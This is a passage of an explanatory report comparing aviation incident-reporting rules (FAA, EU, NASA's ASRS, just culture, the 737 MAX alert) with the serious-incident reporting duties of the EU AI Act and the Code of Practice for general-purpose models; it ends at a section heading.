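The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure or defect has occurred. When the FAA introduced the rule in 1970, it dropped the idea that manufacturers should first have to decide whether a hazard was "imminent", but it left them to decide whether an event was reportable. The FAA's guide for these companies, *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, places that decision after the company has collected information and investigated. The 24-hour limit can therefore allow more time than the drug makers' 15-day limit, which starts when any employee hears of a case.

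### The European rules and their deadlines

In the EU, individuals as well as companies must report safety occurrences. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or people, or could if not corrected. Pilots must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, and so must air traffic controllers, designers, mechanics, airport safety staff and the ground crews who fuel, load and de-ice aircraft. If the captain cannot report, the duty passes to the next crew member in the chain of command.

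The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that must be reported, grouped by the kind of work in which people usually encounter them. For flight crews, the list includes any rejected take-off, a hard landing, a bird strike, smoke or fumes, an encounter with volcanic ash, and fatigue that could impair the crew. It also covers near collisions with other aircraft or the ground, so the United crew's descent in 1974 would be reportable in Europe. Mechanics must also report misleading maintenance instructions that could lead to significant errors. A shorter list applies to simpler aircraft such as light planes.

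The long list spares people much of the judgement about what to report. Every rejected take-off is on it, for example, so a pilot does not have to decide whether a particular one was dangerous. Other entries still require judgement. A manufacturer must report a design defect that "has resulted in or may result in an unsafe condition", and the manufacturer itself first assesses whether a defect may do so.

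Individuals normally report to their employer, and they have 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to do so, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. The employer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the occurrence to report it. Most organisations report to their national authority, but those that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified or approved report to EASA.

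Suppose that at 18:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 an airliner's crew receives a collision warning to climb. The captain has until 18:00 on Thursday to report it to the airline, and does so at 20:00 on Tuesday. The airline must report it to the authority by 20:00 on Friday 9 October. If the airline's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the captain's report, by 5 November. Final results are due as soon as they are available and in principle within three months of that report, by 6 January 2027.

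| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, accidents and incidents | Operator to the NTSB | Accident or listed incident | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days |
| US, defects | Manufacturer to the FAA | Failure or defect that the company determines has caused a listed occurrence, or defect that could | 24 hours after the company's determination |
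| EU, individuals | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, normally to their employer | Listed occurrence | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU, organisations | Employer to the national authority or EASA | Listed occurrence | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU, follow-up | Employer to the same authority | Analysis that finds an actual or potential risk | 30 days for preliminary results, in principle three months for final ones, both from the individual's report |

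National authorities forward the reports to a common European database within 30 days of entering them in their own. The regulation also requires every organisation and member state to run a voluntary system alongside the mandatory one. The voluntary system covers events not on the mandatory list and people who have no duty to report, such as cabin crew who are not reporting in the captain's place.

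### How an ASRS report works

Anyone involved in American aviation can send ASRS a report, on paper or online. The report can describe an event or just a hazard, such as a confusing chart. The form has an identification strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest is for an account of what happened.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles a report after it is filed. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine the accounts. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then send the identification strip back to the reporter as proof of filing, remove everything else that could identify anyone, and eventually destroy the original. After that, NASA cannot identify the reporter, even if the FAA demands it.

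NASA keeps a basic classification of every report but fully analyzes only some, which it adds to the public database. When a report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA alerts them. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway in bad weather. ASRS cannot order anyone to act. If it had existed in 1974, it would have passed the United crew's account to other airlines, but it could not have made the FAA rewrite its clearance rules.

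NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits ASRS with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA runs ASRS, so it is not a neutral judge of the programme, and it admits that nobody can count the accidents that reports have prevented.

### What the reporter gets, and what is excluded

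Confidentiality is one incentive to report, and protection from FAA penalties is another. To claim that protection, a pilot must be able to show that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it. The FAA may still record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. It also may not use the report as evidence in enforcement.

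The waiver also requires that the violation was inadvertent and that the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows the pilot is not competent to fly. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the relevant authorities with the names left in. The policy binds only the FAA, so it does not protect a pilot from a passenger's lawsuit. It covers individuals but not companies, whose only role in ASRS is to forward their employees' reports.

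"Inadvertent" has a narrower meaning than "not deliberate." The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot lost the waiver even though the conduct had not been deliberate. The NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, upheld the decision. A federal appeals court had explained the distinction in 1982, when it ruled against a captain who had landed an airliner at the wrong town in Wyoming. The court reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has spilled it inadvertently, but someone who chose to put the cup on the very edge of a table has not, even if the spill was unintended. Pilots who cut corners and then make a mistake may therefore not have the protection they expected.

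### Just culture

The FAA's waiver is a policy that covers one form, whereas Europe has written a general principle, called just culture, into law. Regulation 376/2014 defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The principle protects a mechanic who fits the wrong bolt because of a confusing manual and reports it, but not one who signs for an inspection that never took place.

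The regulation applies the principle through several prohibitions. Member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches of the law that they learned of only through a report. In any disciplinary or administrative proceedings that do take place, nobody may use the report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Authorities and companies may not use reported information to attribute blame, and the national database must not contain names.

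These protections lapse in cases of wilful misconduct. They also lapse where someone showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Ordinary carelessness does not remove the protections.

A larger gap is that the ban on state proceedings gives way to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still act. Victims also remain free to sue. Member states may choose to extend the protection. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were filing more reports, and more complete ones, but that organisations and states had difficulty putting just culture into practice. This difficulty is unsurprising, since a prosecutor may treat a mistake as a possible offence even when the aviation authority treats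 it as a chance to learn.

Each member state also sets its own penalties. The regulation requires these to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive but gives no amounts. According to its preamble, they should apply to companies that retaliate against reporters, misuse reports or fail to act on dangers they have found, and to people who intentionally fail to report an occurrence when obliged to. Those people also lose their protection. An individual who has made an honest mistake therefore takes a greater legal risk by staying silent than by reporting it, provided that somebody else might reveal it.

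Danish air traffic controllers had little reason to report their own errors, since a report could lead to punishment and newspaper coverage. After the chair of their association explained this on national television in 2000, parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were safe from prosecution and discipline unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence to fail to report or to breach a reporter's confidentiality.

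According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, the Danish air traffic control company Naviair received 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

Danish airspace very probably did not become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must be events that had previously gone unreported. Most of the new reports concerned something less serious than a loss of separation. The comparison covers one company with no control group, and it cannot separate the effect of immunity from the effects of the new penalty for not reporting and the publicity around the law. The figures show how much more controllers reported, not whether flying became safer.

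### Investigators who do not regulate

Like NASA, the NTSB, which investigates accidents, is independent of the FAA. The TWA crash shows why this matters. The FAA wrote the rules on approach clearances, employed the controllers who issued them and had ignored warnings that they were ambiguous, so it would have been judging its own conduct if it had investigated the crash. The NTSB included the FAA's inaction in the official list of causes and sent the agency 14 recommendations.

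The NTSB had been part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, since its creation in 1967. Congress made it fully independent from April 1975, while the TWA investigation was still under way, on the ground that no agency could properly investigate accidents unless it was separate from all other agencies. This independence also limits the NTSB to making recommendations. The FAA did not have to follow its advice after the TWA crash, but accepted much of it, including a requirement for airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching terrain.

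International law follows the same approach. Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, sets the standards for investigating accidents. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". States must keep investigations separate from judicial or administrative proceedings that apportion blame, and since 2016 the annex has required an investigation authority independent of the aviation regulator. Chatzipanagiotis's proposal for the AI Act borrows this arrangement.

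Under Annex 13, courts can still convict a pilot or award damages to families, but they are supposed to do so through their own inquiries, separate from the accident investigation. This separation is meant to keep witnesses candid, and American law reinforces it by barring the NTSB's accident reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### How much gets reported

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 2,568 in March 1996, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). By 2026 it was usually receiving more than 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, with a little over half from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from air traffic controllers.

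Much of this growth reflects convenience, because airlines can forward reports that employees have already written in the company's own system. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, written to renew permission to collect the reports, estimated that about 107,000 of some 126,000 reports a year, or 85 per cent, would arrive this way. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

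Report totals are a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, noticed a decline in reports to a programme for charter operators. It said safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part (AIN, 2025). The waiver also skews the reports ASRS receives, because it gives pilots who strayed from their assigned altitude a reason to file that same week, while someone who noticed a worn sign would report it only out of goodwill.

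Researchers can work out what share of events people report only if they have another way of counting the events, and for most kinds of occurrence they have none. Collisions with birds and other animals are an exception, because they often leave remains or damage. The wildlife biologist Richard Dolbeer has estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported, a high rate for a system that is mainly voluntary in the United States. Researchers have found nearly the reverse for adverse drug reactions, most of which go unreported.

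The comparison makes aviation reporting look somewhat better than it is, because a bird strike is usually unmistakable, whereas a doctor may never connect a patient's symptoms with a drug. Crews also don't risk their careers by reporting a bird strike, so the figure probably overstates how readily they report their own errors. It does show that people will routinely report without being required to when the event is easy to recognise, the form is short and the report can't hurt them.

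### The alert that did not work

These protections help little when a manufacturer has something to report but sees no safety problem. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If they disagree by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, an "AOA Disagree" alert is supposed to appear on the pilots' displays. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate, optional angle-of-attack indicator.

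In August 2017, a few months after the first 737 MAX deliveries, Boeing discovered that an alert was not working on some of the aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that the alert was inoperative on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing's engineers judged that the fault did not affect safety, and the company decided to leave the repair to a software update planned for 2020. It kept delivering aircraft with the fault and told neither the airlines nor the FAA.

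On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21 degrees too high, and flight-control software that relied on that sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. In November, Boeing told the FAA about a fault in the alert that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree, more than a year after discovering it. The FAA's review rated the issue as low risk, but the agency criticised Boeing for not telling operators sooner.

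In its 2019 final report, however, Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, counted the missing alert among the contributing factors, because the message could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew regained control and landed. Their entry in the maintenance log left out the most alarming symptoms, including a stall warning that had continued for most of the flight. As in 1974, the next crew did not know enough about a problem that an earlier crew had survived.

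It is clearer that Boeing should have disclosed the missing alert than that it broke a reporting duty. A missing alert is not among the 13 occurrences listed in section 21.3, and a defect that could lead to one of those occurrences is reportable only if the manufacturer determines that it could. Boeing had concluded that this one could not. The European test of a defect that "may result in an unsafe condition" would also have relied on the judgment of Boeing's engineers. The FAA later told the committee that the alert, once part of the approved design, had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. The delivered planes were therefore non-compliant, but that requirement is a manufacturing rule with no 24-hour deadline.

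In December 2020 Congress required makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including new discoveries that materially change earlier submissions. This requirement probably would not catch a fault like the missing alert if the company again rated it as harmless.

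## The EU AI Act's duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale are safe. But the provider usually works out whether the harm was serious and whether its system contributed to it, a judgement much like the one Boeing made about its missing alert.

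Hardly any provider has had to make that decision yet, because although Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, the rules that make an AI system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The most detailed official reading of the duty, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is still a draft. It gives the duty several aims, including early warning of dangerous patterns and holding providers accountable. The Act therefore uses one reporting channel for purposes that Wei and Heim would probably keep apart.

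### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) lists the four kinds of harm that make an incident or malfunction serious, whether it leads to them directly or indirectly:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
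- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, and gives misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents and malfunctions. These are all common, but a provider has to report one only if it leads to a listed harm.

The Commission adapted its list of harms to health from EU guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, hospital stays, serious psychological illness and even temporary impairment of a bodily function, so the threshold is fairly low. One of the draft's examples is a system that wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, causing a doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

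The threshold for critical infrastructure, meaning the assets and networks an essential service needs, is much higher because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include losing a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace, and losing patient or financial records that nobody can reconstruct. A day-long blackout affecting millions of people would apparently not qualify if engineers then restored the grid, unless it also caused one of the other harms.

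Limb (c) does not contain the word "serious", so read literally it covers a system's rejection of a single job applicant because of her ethnicity, which EU equality law forbids. The Commission thinks this would flood authorities with reports that need no action. Its draft therefore limits the duty to infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people in certain neighbourhoods.

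Some limit of this kind is sensible, but "large scale" has no number attached and does not appear in the Act, so a court could reject it. Limb (c) is also awkward to apply because it depends on a breach of law, which is harder to recognise than an injury. The breach may be the customer's, as when an employer uses a biased screening tool and refuses to hire people because of it. The tool's provider would then have to judge whether the employer had broken the law before it knew whether to report.

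The draft treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose. The damage should also exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. The Commission adds that the scale of the harm and its monetary value generally matter too. Without that addition, one broken kitchen appliance would count as a serious incident. The Commission's examples of serious environmental harm are contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems.

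### Direct and indirect causes

The Commission counts an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened, or more probably than not would not have happened, without it.

An AI system can also cause harm indirectly, through a human decision. In the draft's examples, a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because a system misread a scan, and a bank refuses a loan because a system wrongly rated the applicant as unreliable. Many high-risk systems advise people who then act, so few incidents involving them would be reportable if a human decision broke the chain of causation.

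The draft excludes harm caused by users' wrong or unexpected use of a system, but not harm caused by its intended use or by misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider could try to interpret this exclusion very broadly, for instance by blaming a doctor for trusting the software too much. That argument should fail, because the Act's rules on human oversight require providers to account for over-reliance on a system's output in their designs.

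Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes each incident comes from one system and one occurrence. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit coordination, and to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems reacted to each other and share prices fell sharply within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour.

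The Commission's test already covers some harms that involve two systems. If two systems together cause a harm that neither would have caused alone, both providers would have to report, because removing either system would have prevented the harm. The test works badly when either system alone would have caused the harm, or when each did exactly what its provider promised and so arguably neither malfunctioned. A larger limit of Article 73 is that the kinds of systems in the fuel and trading examples are not on the Act's high-risk list, so even perfect guidance on causation would not make their providers report.

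### From suspicion to report

A provider does not need proof before it reports. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due immediately once the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. An outer limit, which runs from awareness of the incident, prevents the provider from investigating indefinitely:

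| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one it comes from, or one that the same operator commits in at least three member states at once. Under the Commission's draft, the two-day limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

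The Act does not say when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident. The period more plausibly starts when the provider knows of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system than when it has found the cause. A provider might argue for the later date because a serious incident is by definition one to which the AI system led. But on that reading the outer limit would be pointless, because the report is already due immediately once the provider has found the cause.

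Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the high-risk systems they use. When they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer itself. The Commission's draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. The authority should therefore receive reports of most incidents from both the provider and the deployer, which makes it riskier for a provider not to report.

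Suppose a company starts selling software for ranking emergency calls in January 2028, and a fire brigade buys it. On 6 March the software gives a call about smoke a low priority, and a resident dies. The brigade finds the ranking in its logs on 9 March and tells the company and the authority on 10 March. On 14 March the company's engineers begin to suspect that a recent update made the software misjudge callers with a strong regional accent. The company must report at once, even though it has not proved this. Without that suspicion, the company would have had until 20 March, ten days after it heard from the brigade.

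That date assumes that the company's own awareness counts. Article 73 refers to the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and if the brigade's awareness counted, the deadline would be 19 March. If the brigade then took two weeks to pass on its finding, the deadline would expire before the company had heard of the death, which would make little sense. The phrase probably refers to deployers that have to report an incident themselves because they cannot reach the provider, and the Commission's draft mostly mentions only the provider's awareness.

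The report goes to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred or, if the provider does not know the location, where the deployer has its business. The provider may file an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such alterations.

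This resembles the American rule that an airline must preserve the wreckage after a crash, but an AI system may still be in use elsewhere during the investigation. The software company in the example would want to undo its update that same night, in case callers to another brigade were at risk. Article 73 allows this, because it requires the company only to inform the authority first, not to wait for permission.

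The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a withdrawal or recall, under the EU's market surveillance rules. It must inform the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. For infringements of fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

### Where other reporting law takes over

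Where other EU law already covers the other kinds of incident, Article 73 covers only those under limb (c), which concerns fundamental rights. This applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. The draft's example of a misread scan would therefore usually fall outside Article 73. Software that interprets scans for doctors is generally a medical device, so its maker would report the patient's injury under the medical device rules.

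The same reduction applies to systems for listed uses if their providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The Commission's draft cites the Digital Operational Resilience Act for the financial sector and the CER and NIS2 directives for critical infrastructure. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. According to the draft, only infringements of fundamental rights remain reportable under the AI Act for AI systems in critical infrastructure. One example is a system that systematically cuts off low-income areas during power shortages because it uses a proxy for household income.

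Under this conclusion, limb (b) would rarely apply, because the systems most likely to disrupt a power grid are the ones that help run it. The conclusion also goes further than the text of Article 73, which reduces the duty only if the *provider* is subject to an equivalent one. NIS2 covers a power company but may not cover the firm that sells it software. Under the Act's wording, a firm outside NIS2 keeps the whole duty, including the two-day limit. The draft is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it tells providers to treat a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident too if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it.

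Reporting duties still overlap where the reduction does not apply. A provider of AI for lifts or toys may have to report one incident under both the AI Act and the law on that product. The Cyber Resilience Act may also apply to security incidents. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The Commission has promised to explain how such duties fit with Article 73.

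### Who is bound, and from when

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities that companies would depend on were late. Article 113, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the test for high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

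Article 73 has therefore formally applied since that date, but it binds providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which sets out what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are also exempt from the Act, apart from its ban on certain practices, unless their design later changes significantly. The provider of a recruitment tool that went on sale in autumn 2026 therefore has no reporting duty now, and will have none in December 2027 if the design stays the same.

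The exemption also covers copies sold later because, according to the regulation's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. A company that launches a tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without having to report a serious incident, although few AI products go that long without a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

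Companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them are the most likely to be bound by Article 73 already. Article 60, which governs such tests and has applied since August 2026, requires these companies to report serious incidents in line with Article 73. The exemption for older systems does not cover them, because a system being tested is not yet on the market. Article 60 also refers directly to the list of uses in Annex III, which a tester can read without relying on Article 6, though it is still arguable that no system can be high-risk while Article 6 is postponed.

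Official and unofficial sources give different dates for when the reporting duty starts to apply. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 for Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank's dates are more useful for nearly every company, even though they do not follow from the wording of Article 113.

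The 2026 regulation did not change the text of Article 3(49) or Article 73, but it changed who receives some reports. If the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the system's provider generally reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems built into very large online platforms or search engines also generally report to the AI Office. Providers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report incidents involving the models themselves.

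The regulation also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including one on incident reporting, to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already excluded in the same way.

### Vague terms and unfinished guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. No final version had appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the 2026 amendments, and Latvijas Banka still lists the document as a draft on a page that gives the new dates. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, as described in Mondaq's *AESIA's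 Specialised Technical Guides*. If other countries do the same, the meaning of "serious" could vary between them.

Companies' main complaint about the Act's high-risk rules has been that they cannot tell in advance what the rules require. The Commission has promised to explain the rules but has left the definition unchanged. Its proposal for the 2026 regulation, published by the Council of the EU, responded to stakeholders' concerns partly by announcing further guidance on applying the Act alongside other EU laws, including guidance on serious incidents. The Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, asked for practical examples and for issues the final guidance should clarify.

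A safety officer can check a case against the draft's list of health harms, its tests for irreversible damage and its 24-hour limit for deployers. The draft is much weaker on the terms that decide borderline cases. It does not define awareness or give a figure for "large scale", and it seems to treat a reasonable likelihood of a link as a probability above one half, although the phrase could ordinarily mean a lower probability. Several lists end in bracketed dots, and the passage on when providers should involve the bodies that certify products stops after a colon.

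Where the duty is vague, a cautious provider can protect itself by filing an incomplete report within the time limit, though this adds some paperwork. A provider that would rather not report can argue over each undefined term, much as American car makers did when the rules on defect documents were unclear.

### The fine for failing to report

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. The list covers the general obligations of providers in Article 16, those of importers, distributors and deployers, certain duties of certification bodies, and transparency rules. The 2026 regulation added duties to cooperate along the supply chain, but the list does not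 include Article 73.

A provider that fails to report can still fall into this tier indirectly. Article 16 requires a quality management system that meets Article 17, and Article 17 requires that system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without such procedures is clearly in breach, but one that has good procedures and ignores them in a single case is harder to penalise this way, unless the regulator can show that the procedures were never put into practice.

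Article 16 also requires corrective action under Article 20, which is a more promising route for a regulator. Under Article 20, a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Many serious incidents would reveal such a risk, and a provider that did not report it would breach Article 20. The route does not cover an incident that threatened only property or the environment. Articles 16, 17 and 20 are in the postponed part of the Act, so regulators cannot use them before December 2027.

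Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, including a breach of Article 73, but it gives no amounts. The 2026 regulation added administrative fines to the warnings and non-monetary measures that Article 99(1) already expressly mentioned. One country could therefore punish a missed report with a large fine and another with a warning.

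The list in Article 99(4) also includes Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, so a fire brigade's failure to tell the software company about a death falls within the €15 million tier, at least where national law allows fines against public bodies. Oddly, the software company's failure to tell the authority falls outside that tier unless the regulator can use one of the indirect routes.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level under the new Article 75c for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover for not reporting a serious incident. If an independent firm builds a competing tool on the same model and does not report the same kind of incident, the direct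 penalty depends on the member state whose authority takes up the case.

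## The EU AI Act's duty for the most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk AI system, so Article 73 does not cover it. If a chatbot contributes to a user's death, the AI Act may still require the company that developed the underlying model to report it. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document ..." relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

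According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Releasing a model as open source does not remove the duty.

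Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. That could mean within hours for a power grid failure, or within several weeks for a subtle bias that takes statistical work to confirm. The article also relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which is written for AI systems. A model is only one component of a system, and the Act does not explain how to apply the definition to a model.

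### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the missing numbers. Working groups under independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and Commitment 9 of that chapter deals with serious incidents. The deadlines largely match those of Article 73:

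| Event to which the model's involvement led | Initial report under the Code | Limit under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | None specific to such breaches |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
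| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which is a clearer starting point than the one in Article 73. If a provider reads about a blackout in the newspaper, its two-day period starts only when it learns that its model was involved.

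The Code is less clear about the deadline for suspected harm. A provider must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but the deadline is counted from the day it learns that the model was involved. A company might know on 1 March that a hospital was using its model when a patient died, but have no reason to blame the model until 20 March. On a literal reading, the ten-day deadline would have passed on 11 March. The sensible reading is that the company must report at once on 20 March.

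The deadlines are also better read as maximums. Article 55 and Commitment 9 both require reports without undue delay, so a provider that has everything it needs on the first day has little excuse for waiting until the tenth. However, the Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

### What the reports contain

The initial report must cover seven points, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

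- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the material available that shows the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

If the provider does not yet know something on the list, it records that in the report. As under the American drug rules, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

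Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. By then the provider must have added a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must also have added any patterns from its monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. It can cover several similar incidents within the reporting period in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first.

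Suppose a provider learns on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its models. The initial report is due by Monday 8 March. If the provider files it that day, an update is due by 5 April. If the provider closes the security hole and finishes dealing with the resulting risks on 22 April, the final report is due by 21 June.

An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider initially decides when that has happened, and there is no deadline for resolving the incident. A full root cause analysis could therefore take a year or more, although the updates must include whatever parts of it are available. Under European aviation law, final results are generally due within about three months of the first report.

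The Commission has also published a template for these reports. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal wrote that one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years.

### How a provider finds out

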